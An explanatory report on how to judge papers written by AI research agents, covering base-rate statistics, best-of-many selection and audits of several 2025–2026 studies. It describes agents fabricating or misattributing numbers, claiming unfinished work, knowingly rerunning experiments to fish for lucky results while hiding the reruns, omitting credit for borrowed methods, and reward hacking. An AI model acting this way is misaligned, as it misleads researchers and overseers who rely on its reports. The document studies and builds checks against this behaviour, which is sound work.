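An increase in the number of AI papers does not by itself make each paper that passes less believable. If ten times as many claims arrive and the same share are true, ten times as many true claims and ten times as many false ones pass, so the PPV stays at 15%. The PPV falls if a smaller share of the extra claims are true, or if reviewers with more to read check each claim less carefully.

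| Situation | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims, 10 true | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 10,000 claims, 100 true | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10,000 claims, still only 10 true | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 claims, 10 true, specificity down to 80% | 9 | 198 | 4% |

Even when the PPV holds steady, the number of false claims in circulation grows from about 50 to 495.

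Ioannidis and his critics had a similar argument about his claim that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams work on the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that his equation gives the probability that a claim is true when all we know is that at least one of several teams got a positive result. The probability that a single study's positive result is true (its PPV) does not depend on how many other studies exist. Ioannidis answered that competing teams may highlight their positive results and leave out the rest. Both points are correct, and which one applies depends on whether the screener sees every attempt or only the successes.

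Suppose a research agent can revise and resubmit a failed paper, for up to ten tries in all, and each try gives a false claim a fresh 5% chance of passing. The chance that a false claim passes at least once is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Nearly all the true claims get through, but so do about 397 of the 990 false ones, and the PPV falls from 15% to about 2.5%. If fourteen tries were allowed, a false claim would be more likely than not to pass.

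In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programming tasks in which a model can keep writing solutions until one passes the tests. If the tests sometimes pass wrong code, accuracy has an upper limit, however much computing power is used for more attempts. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A screening process that allows resubmission should therefore keep the record of failures with the paper.

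### Picking the best of many runs

Selection can also happen before the screener sees anything. An agent may run an experiment many times and write up only the best run. If all the runs are equally worthless and differ only by luck, the best one will still look good. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for how good it will look, in standard deviations above the average:

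expected best of N ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. On average, the best of 10 worthless runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

Suppose this time that the new training in the invented paper on deception does nothing. The model gives deceptive answers 20% of the time on average, but the rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of 10 runs would average about 14%, and the best of 100 about 10%. An agent that reported only the best of 100 runs could claim that its method halves deception, and it would have a real log file to support the number.

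A reader can't judge how much evidence a result provides without knowing how many runs the agent made. Suppose a paper reports a result so good that a worthless method would match it in only one run out of 200. The paper would report the same number whether the agent made one run or 100. If it made one, the result is strong evidence, but if it made 100, a worthless method would have a 39% chance of matching the result at least once.

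When the number of attempts is known, the simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the significance threshold by that number. With 10 attempts, a result has to reach 0.005 instead of 0.05. The correction reduces false passes but also dismisses more true results. After a correction for 100 attempts, a study that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect has only about a 25% chance. The correction is also too strict when the attempts are near-copies of each other, because 100 slight variations on one experiment are less likely to produce at least one false pass than 100 unrelated experiments.

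Investment research has the same problem, and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) is unusually open about it. The researchers kept a ledger of their trials, which had reached 545 when they evaluated their planned trading strategies. This let them compare a strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) with the ratio expected from the best of 545 unskilled trials, whereas a reader who saw only the best strategy would have compared it with zero. For one strategy, the expected ratio was 0.26 a day, far above what any of the strategies achieved.

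Fresh data can correct the estimate even if nobody kept count of the versions tried. The agent, or preferably someone else, tests the one selected version on data that played no part in the selection, so the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a set of test questions. The final score was higher than accuracy on questions held back from the process, by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration on average, although a single estimate of the gain could still be off by about 6 points.

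Held-out data is a reliable check only if it hasn't already been used to choose the result. An agent that tests 100 versions on it and reports the best is now selecting on the held-out data. Correcting for multiple attempts also doesn't fix leakage, in which the test answers get into the training data or the analysis. Kamitani and Shirakawa explain that leakage needs a separate remedy, verification on data the system could not have seen. For the deception paper, a reader would learn more from one run of the chosen method on newly written questions than from the log of the best run.

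### Estimating a source's reliability

For a source that produces many claims, such as one research agent, a screener can estimate the base rate by checking each claim in a random sample as thoroughly as possible. Ioannidis similarly proposed large, careful studies of well-established findings to see how often they are confirmed.

Suppose 47 of 50 audited claims hold up. The raw rate is 94%, but a sample of 50 could overstate the true rate by chance. A common approach starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely before the audit. The estimate is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of claims audited plus two. Here that is 48/52, or about 92%, and the true rate is probably between 84% and 98%.

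At a base rate of 92%, a claim that passes our original check is more than 99% likely to be true, compared with 15% when only 1 claim in 100 was true. A claim from this source that fails the check still has about a 56% chance of being true, because the check wrongly rejects one true claim in ten and the source makes few false ones. Automatically rejecting this source's failed claims would therefore be a mistake more often than not.

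The sample has to be random, because if the source chooses which claims to submit for audit, the 92% applies only to its best work. The audited claims also have to resemble the ones the screener cares about. An agent may be right about 47 of 50 routine measurements and still be wrong almost every time it announces a breakthrough, so breakthrough claims need their own audit, even if there are only a few to sample.

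An estimate of an agent's reliability can also become outdated when the agent changes. Suppose an older version got 5 of 50 audited claims right and the new version gets 47 of 50. Pooling the two audits gives an estimate of about 52%, which is far off for both versions. Someone who relies on the old record will dismiss a lot of true claims. Reliability can also get worse. If developers train an agent to pass a particular check, more of its false claims may pass too, so the screener has to measure again how well the check catches false claims, as well as how reliable the agent is. The safest practice is probably to audit a few claims continuously, start a new count with each major version, and give older results less weight.

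### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

Carl Sagan popularized the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If "extraordinary" means improbable, the maxim agrees with Bayes' rule. A claim that starts at a probability of 1% needs a Bayes factor of 99 to become as likely true as false, and one that starts at one in a million needs a factor of about a million.

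Ordinary statistical evidence falls well short of that. Goodman and Greenland calculate that, under their assumptions, a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a Bayes factor of only 2.7, which raises a claim's probability from 1% to about 3%. A p-value of exactly 0.001 has a Bayes factor of 99, which raises the probability from 1% to 50%. So a single study can make an implausible claim plausible, but only if its result is much stronger than the usual standard for publication.

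The maxim is misleading if people take it to mean that the evidence must be of some special kind. Two ordinary checks with a likelihood ratio of 18 each have a combined ratio of 324 if they are independent, which is how the claims in our example got from 1% to 77%. Five such checks would make a one-in-a-million claim more likely true than false. In practice it is very hard to find five checks that share no weaknesses, and Ioannidis's ceiling applies to checks that do share one. If 1% of false claims would pass every check because of a shared flaw, a claim that starts at one in a thousand can't get above about 9% unless it also passes a check without that flaw.

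"Extraordinary" can also mean important, and the formula has no term for importance. If a claim to have cured a disease or solved deception has the same prior probability as a dull claim, the same evidence makes both equally believable. The important claim may still deserve more checking before anyone acts on it, because a mistake would have worse consequences. Screeners who confuse the two meanings can dismiss a claim as improbable when it is only important. Even an improbable claim deserves attention once it has passed a good check. At 15% it is still probably false, but it is about 15 times as likely to be true as it was when it arrived, which may well justify a second check.

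## How AI research agents inflate their results

To find out how far to trust research agents, several groups in 2025 and 2026 compared batches of agent-written papers with the code and logs behind them. In most of the batches, many of the papers made claims that their own records did not support. The share varied enormously between agents, though, and in one study the agents were more likely to drop a good claim than to invent one.

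### Papers that contradict their own records

The most demanding of these audits is *Into the Unknown*, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to draw on their own papers and propose follow-ups that nobody had yet published. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a faster way to choose where an automated experiment should measure next. About half the problems are exploratory, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question rather than just raise a score.

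Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, plus a written task specification, and had to return a new paper with its own code and logs. It had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, a machine with eight powerful GPUs (the chips that run most AI training). When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it check whether its submission was complete, for up to five rounds. The specification listed every condition for passing, including that numbers in the paper must trace back to a log entry, so no agent failed because of a hidden requirement.

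Each of the three conditions (integrity, completeness and sufficiency) is a list of specific questions about the submission, and a paper must pass every question to meet the condition. Completeness, for example, requires files such as a plan saved before the final evaluation. Sufficiency is the scientist's own standard. In the problem about choosing measurements, the top result is a method that matches the final accuracy of two older methods with at most half as many measurements, on at least four of five test functions.

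Of the 135 papers, 21 met the integrity condition, one was complete and none was sufficient. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these faults. Only two papers contained the crudest kind of faking, in which the agent wrote results directly into the code and presented them as computed.

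| Agent | Papers that met the integrity condition (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Papers whose numbers contradicted the evidence (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 14 |
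| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 |

The gap between the agents would remain under a less strict pass mark. If a paper needed to pass only 90% of the integrity questions, GPT-6 Astra would have 13 acceptable papers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 would have nine each, and the other six agents would still have none.

A paper that gives the wrong setting for one training run fails the integrity condition, even if the error makes no difference to the result or makes the method look worse. The 114 failures should therefore not all be read as attempts to deceive. The 68 papers that presented unfinished work as complete are a better measure of overclaiming, and they are still half of all the papers.

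GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain than it appears in the table, because the model also graded the papers, and AI judges tend to favor their own output. Lee and colleagues tested the grader by showing each scientist three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper. The grader's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a follow-up had met its goal. But GPT-6 Astra had not written any of those follow-ups, and the questions put to the scientists were not directly about integrity.

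The agents took 1,943 hours to produce the papers, about 14 hours each, and the grader took 63 hours to evaluate them, about 28 minutes each. The 63 hours leave out the time that the scientists spent setting the standard, so the comparison doesn't settle whether checking can keep up with writing. An AI system drafted the specifications and the lists of questions, and the scientists then made 112 edits to them. A reviewer who receives an unexpected paper on an unfamiliar question has no such list and would first have to write one.

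In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three agents with ResearchArena. The agents chose their own questions within 13 areas of computer science and wrote 117 papers, at a cost of about $9 per paper. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its files.

| Fault | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
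| Paper contradicts its own files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too little evidence for the question | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Missing parts of the planned experiments | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues describe all the contradictions as fabrication, but some of the numbers may be real results attributed to the wrong experiment.

Codex reported its work much more honestly than Kimi Code did, but partly because it attempted less and so had fewer gaps to cover up. Codex planned about six experiments for each paper and often presented the work as a pilot study. Kimi Code planned 13 experiments for each paper, spent only 4.1 hours on the whole process (Claude Code spent 13 hours), and sometimes reported results for comparison methods that it had never run. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, so a screener who checked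 only honesty would pass a lot of weak work from Codex.

More computing power did not help. When Zhang and colleagues repeated eight of the areas with Codex on much faster hardware, the average score from AI reviewers who could see the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test, set 201 open-ended research tasks in machine learning. According to Lee and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the tasks they were given in this test. This figure includes both invented numbers and real numbers from faulty experiments, and it describes models from 2025.

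### Lucky runs and missing credit

An agent can also overclaim without reporting any false numbers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the clearest example, which comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned to predict text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had introduced SDPO in a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

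GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. Correcting for the extra time and counting only the gain within the task's rules lowers the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

When Fable 5 and Sol could not make progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. According to the transcripts, both agents knew that the repeats would make their results look better than they really were, but went ahead. Fable 5 wrote that the extra runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

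This kind of inflation would pass many of the checks that catch the faults in *Into the Unknown*, because the best run has a real log. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* shows one way to prevent it. In the test it describes, agents try to speed up the training of a small image classifier. The testers ran each solution 200 times to measure its score, so a single lucky run could have little effect on the score.

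Both agents in InnovationEval also exaggerated how new their work was. They described their techniques in detail even though the techniques did very little, and barely mentioned the earlier methods that their own reasoning showed they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader would still have concluded that the agents had found something new and useful.

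Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the answer to the task, the SDPO paper, in their training data, but neither fully solved it and both misdescribed what they had done. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main innovation.

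InnovationEval covers only one research problem so far. Its comparison with SDPO is also harsh, because people wrote up SDPO after it had worked. Most human researchers trying to invent a training technique on the same budget would probably fall well short of it too. The 15% is therefore a poor guide to how agents compare with a typical researcher. The evidence on misleading write-ups does not depend on this comparison, because it comes from checking each agent's report against its own transcript.

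### Experiments that nobody ran

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* how invented results got into papers written by a research agent they built. The agent starts from a published paper and its code, proposes an improvement, and keeps changing the code until the new method beats the old one. It then writes a paper. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from early 2025, did the coding.

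The developers examined three finished papers and found descriptions of side experiments that the system had never run, despite an explicit instruction to leave out nonexistent results. The main results did not have this problem, but the supporting material did, including ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. Reviewers tend to look less closely at supporting material, and a check of only the headline number would have missed the invented experiments.

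Feedback from an AI reviewer made the problem worse during development. When the reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, the system often made some up, and the reviewer raised the draft's score. Miyai and colleagues told the system not to invent data, but that was not enough. Giving it a well-organized summary of the real results, with each experiment's settings and outcome, helped more, though the system still invented some results.

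The system also produced false improvements by writing bad code. One of its tasks was to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The test program fed in the images in batches that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and the system adjusted its scores using each batch's average, which leaked information about the right answer into the scores. Someone who knew the field would have spotted the error at once, but the numbers in the log were real and matched the paper.

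### Agents that dropped their best claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents don't always exaggerate when they can, although these studies might suggest that they do. It introduced a method called shadow evaluation, in which researchers who have finished a paper but not yet made it public give its central question to an agent. The agent works without seeing the paper, and the researchers grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

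Kirgis and colleagues ran two shadow evaluations with Claude Opus 4.8. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about finding a way to detect when a model that analyzes tables encounters unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional money for GPUs. The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

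The agents' reporting was much better than their research. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents started with more appealing claims and abandoned them when the results were bad. In the persona study, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. In the other study, a new experiment seemed to turn a disappointing result into a positive one, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the results were known, seven of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or manipulate the statistics.

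The lead agent in each study could hand parts of the job to subagents, and in five cases a subagent made up or misrepresented a result. The lead agents caught all five, so none reached the final papers. But they had been specifically instructed to double-check the subagents' work, and other agents may not be. The count would also omit any misreport that both the lead agent and the researchers missed.

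The papers still overclaimed, but in the negative direction. In the study of tabular data, the agent tried six signals it had designed, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments were too small or narrow to detect an effect that might well exist. In the persona study, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it chose the first after five hours and ignored the others.

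An unjustified negative claim can do as much harm as an unjustified positive one. If other researchers believe that no signal exists, they may stop looking for it. Screeners may let unjustified negative claims through because a paper that reports failure sounds modest. The agents also added caveats whenever an AI reviewer criticized their drafts, which made the claims safer but did not improve the experiments.

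Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same behavior. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly, but it based that result on experiments that were too small.

Two research questions is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed them to present failure as a finding. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. That limit may also have lowered Fable 5's performance in InnovationEval.

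Claude Opus 4.8 behaved very differently in *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 of its papers failed the integrity condition and nine claimed work that the agent had not completed. The two studies measured slightly different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation in favor of a better story, while Lee and colleagues counted any serious mismatch between a paper and its records. The instruction to double-check probably helped too. A model's rate of false claims seems to depend a good deal on how people set up the work, so a rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

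### Why do agents inflate their results?

One explanation is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. This can happen because developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well. Owen and Bye think reward hacking probably explains the reruns in InnovationEval, although they say confusion or incoherent behavior could also have contributed. The invented ablation studies fit this explanation too, since they earned the Jr. AI Scientist a better review.

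The shadow evaluations don't rule out reward hacking, even though the agents gave up the claims most likely to impress a conference. The agents were getting feedback from AI reviewers, and Zhang and colleagues noticed that AI reviewers give credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not. An agent trying to please an AI reviewer might therefore make a modest negative claim instead.

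Another explanation is that agents check their own work badly. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts, apparently drawn from an earlier set of 105 papers, and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted weak or contradictory evidence that its work was finished. In one case, Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. Fable 5 then wrote a checking program that took its list of experiments from the same faulty schedule, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never been scheduled. The agent could have made this mistake without intending to mislead anyone.

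Poor checking can't explain why agents would knowingly repeat runs to get a better score. It also doesn't explain by itself why mistakes would favor the agent, since careless errors should go in both directions. The errors that remain could still be mostly favorable if agents investigate disappointing results and accept pleasing ones, as people often do. Counting how many wrong numbers make the method look better or worse would help distinguish careless mistakes from the pursuit of a high score.

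Agents may also lose track of their own files. A long project can produce hundreds of logs and many versions of the code, more than a model can process at once. In Miyai and colleagues' experience, agents invented less when given a well-organized summary of the real results, which supports this explanation. They also found that the code became harder to describe accurately after many rounds of changes.

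Lee and colleagues compared different problems attempted by the same agent and found that neither the running time nor the number of steps had a meaningful association with the share of integrity questions passed. If lost files were the main cause, longer projects should have more integrity problems. In ResearchArena, Kimi Code finished fastest and contradicted its files most often. These comparisons are rough, since a long run might just mean that the agent was being careful, but they suggest that the length of a project is not the main problem.

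The last explanation is that language models imitate the published papers they learn from. These papers usually report successes, include ablation studies and explain why the method works, so a model may include the same parts even when it lacks the evidence for them. Miyai and colleagues saw their system write plausible but groundless explanations of why a method did well, which is consistent with imitation. But reviewers ask for the same parts, so an agent seeking a good review would produce them too. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why Codex wrote so many cautious pilot studies.

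Existing evidence can separate some of these causes in particular cases. The InnovationEval transcripts show that poor record-keeping did not cause the reruns, because the agents had written down what the reruns would do. The organized summaries show that missing information was part of the problem in the Jr. AI Scientist. No study here trained the same model with and without a reward for apparent success, so training is a plausible but untested underlying cause. An easier test would be to give one agent the same problem twice and promise full marks for an honest report of failure only the second time. If the false claims mostly disappeared, that would point to pursuit of a high score, but if they stayed, poor checking or lost files would be more likely.

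The cause of an inflated result matters to a screener because it affects which remedy will work. Better records and an instruction to double-check should help with an agent that makes careless mistakes, but they would help much less with one that deliberately selects its best run and already keeps its records in order.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models did better in *Into the Unknown*, but the improvement was uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had six papers that met the integrity condition, and the newer GPT-6 Astra had 11. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had none, and Opus 5.5 had four. Opus 5 passed a slightly smaller share of the integrity questions than Opus 4.8.

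These rates are imprecise because each agent wrote only 15 papers. With a uniform prior, GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 15 papers give an estimate of about 71%, with the true rate probably between 48% and 89%. For an agent with no successes in 15, the estimate is about 6%, but the true rate could be as high as 21%. Even so, the best agent is clearly more reliable than the worst. A screener who applied the overall rate of 16% to GPT-6 Astra would reject many honest papers.

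An agent that reports its experiments honestly may still overstate how new its ideas are. GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity in *Into the Unknown*, but in InnovationEval it rebuilt an existing method, SDPO, without mentioning the original. Screeners who check its numbers less strictly because of its good record should still search the literature for earlier versions of its ideas.

Such rates may become harder to keep up to date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

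Comparing failure rates from different studies can be a misleading way to track progress. GPT-5.4 contradicted its own files in 5% of its ResearchArena papers, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed the integrity condition in 60% of its papers for *Into the Unknown*. The 12-fold difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models became less honest, because *Into the Unknown* set harder problems and graded each paper on more questions. To learn whether a new version is more reliable than the old one, a screener has to give both versions the same problems and grade their papers in the same way.

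## Tracing results to records and running the work again

The easiest way to check a number in a paper is to see whether it is consistent with the other numbers reported around it. A screener can do this for every submission, without data, code or help from the author.

### Checks that need only the manuscript

A free program called statcheck does this for significance tests. Psychologists usually report a test as a test statistic (how far the data depart from what we would expect if there were no effect), its degrees of freedom (roughly, how many independent pieces of information went into it) and a p-value. The first two determine the p-value, so statcheck recalculates it and compares the result with the printed one. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an article that reported a chi-squared statistic of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and a p-value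 of .002. The p-value for those numbers is almost exactly 1. It would be .002 with one degree of freedom, so the printed degrees of freedom may be the mistake. An inconsistency shows that something in the reported test is wrong, but the conclusion may still be right.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value. One in eight had a gross inconsistency, one that may have changed whether the result counted as significant. The rates per p-value are much lower, at 9.7% for inconsistencies and 1.4% for gross inconsistencies, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. Gross errors were more common among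 p-values reported as significant. This may be because researchers check disappointing results more carefully, or because journals are more likely to publish a mistake that produces a positive finding.

The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the sample size. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.48. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers can have a mean of 3.48. With 21 people, a total of 73 would give 3.476, which rounds to 3.48, so the mistake could be a misprinted sample size.

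Brown and Heathers found 71 psychology articles that they could test this way, and about half had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 of these articles and received it for nine. All nine contained at least one reporting error.

GRIM becomes weaker as samples grow. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean with random decimals would pass one time in five. With 50 answers it would pass half the time, and with 100 or more it would always pass. GRIM also works on some AI results. Accuracy on a 40-question test moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points, so a single run cannot score 81.3%. But many AI tests have hundreds of questions, and averaging several runs makes the steps smaller.

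Passing either check is weak evidence that a paper's results are sound. An agent that calculates its statistics with standard software will report consistent numbers even if the data are invented. Many papers also contain no results that the programs can read. In the experimental philosophy study, statcheck found readable results in only 174 of 220 articles, and machine-learning papers rarely report tests in the format it needs.

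### Finding the run behind a number

A screener who has a research agent's files can apply a stricter test by looking for the run that produced each number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (October 2026) describe a program that does this without a language model. They tested it on papers from *Into the Unknown*, which released the agents' working files.

The program starts with the paper's source text and extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips plain whole numbers, which are mostly counts and dates. It stores each number with the surrounding words or, if the number is in a table, with the row label, column heading and caption.

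It then searches the result files that the agent's code wrote, such as logs and data tables, for every value that would round to the printed number. It ignores the agent's drafts, notes and code, since an agent can type a number there without running anything. It also ignores large dumps of raw data, where a match is weak evidence.

Next, the program scores how well each candidate's label fits the sentence. If C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the candidate's label and file name, then

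score = (words in both C and E) / √[(words in C or E) × (words in C)]

Suppose C has nine words, E has six and they share three. Together they have 12 different words, so the score is 3/√(12 × 9), or about 0.29. A candidate needs at least 0.12. Including the number of different words in the formula penalizes long, vague labels that would otherwise match almost any sentence.

A folder full of similar results could still produce a good score by luck. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, made by moving the number up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If the real number's score reaches the threshold and is higher than every decoy's, the program certifies the number. Otherwise the number should go to a human reviewer.

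In one paper, an agent wrote that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in an output file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The score was 0.38, no decoy matched it, and the program certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder (a component that compresses data). That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

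### Misattributed or made up?

To see what kinds of errors the agents made, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results rather than settings, and 53 of those results had no proper support. For 47 of the 53, the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The annotators could find no source for the other six. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

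One agent reported a fidelity (closeness to a target quantum state) of 0.9992 for its own method, but the files recorded that value for the baseline. Others reported a standard deviation as an error rate, or the result of a single seed as the average over three, which can make a lucky run look typical.

However, the count alone doesn't prove that the agents copied real results into the wrong place. When the researchers altered numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. An invented number could often match by coincidence too, and the annotators would then have labeled it misattributed. For example, one printed multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The cases where an agent confused two closely related results are better evidence of misattribution than the 81%.

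For the same reason, searching the files for a number is almost useless as a check. In the labeled samples, a simple search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The full program did much better. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, but it certified only about 23% of all results.

A number that the program doesn't certify is still probably traceable. Of the 126 results it left uncertified in the labeled samples, 80 were traceable and 46 were unsupported, so rejecting them all would have discarded mostly good numbers. The program often missed the right source because a sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match, or because a vaguely labeled log entry scored higher than the correct one.

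The 92% also depends on what share of results were traceable before certification. In the samples the researchers held back for a final test, about 69% of all results and about 95% of certified results were traceable, after adjusting for the sampling. Certification therefore multiplied the odds that a result was traceable by roughly 8.5. If only a quarter of an agent's numbers were traceable, the same factor would give a certified number about a 74% chance of being traceable.

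Across 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in how traceable the agents' numbers are. Some of the gap may instead come from how well the program finds each agent's traceable numbers. The program found only about a third of the traceable numbers in the held-back papers, but it must have found most of Astra's to certify 76% of everything Astra reported. Astra may label its files more clearly, which would make its numbers easier for the program to find.

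A language model can help with the numbers the program can't certify. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. It seems sensible to use the model to decide which of the uncertified numbers a person should check first.

### Recomputing the numbers

The provenance program has to guess which result a sentence refers to. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) avoids this by having the agent that writes the paper supply a recipe for each number, a few lines of code that calculate it from the raw data. A program runs the recipe and checks whether the answer rounds to the printed number. The recipe may not contain the printed number, and the data files it reads must not have changed since the writing session began. The second rule prevents an agent from creating a file to support its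 own claim.

One comparison of checking methods used a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers based on ten real research projects. People recalculated 122 of these, including all those that the program or two AI auditors had marked as doubtful, and found 16 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 14 of the 16. An earlier program that looked up stored values caught only three, because many of the numbers were newly calculated and not stored in any file.

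The recipes also raised 27 false alarms among the 122 numbers, so a failed check is again only a reason to look more closely. The recipes missed two errors because they calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one case, an agent reported 14 data series and its recipe counted 14 entries, but two were variants of others, so the right number was 12.

Nguyen and Bagci also tested when the check should run. They planted 138 errors in 24 papers, most of which made the paper's own method look better, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise the papers. With no check, about 3.1 errors per paper remained. When the check was optional for the agent, about 3.0 remained. When it ran automatically after each edit, none remained, even if the agent had instructions not to weaken the headline results. These tests favored the program because every planted error was in a number that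 already had a correct recipe.

PaperAnchor suits a laboratory that runs its own agents better than a reviewer who receives a finished paper without recipes. If the recipes come with the paper, rechecking it is quick. In the main test, this took about a second or less for six of the eight projects and about 80 seconds for the slowest.

### What logs and code reveal

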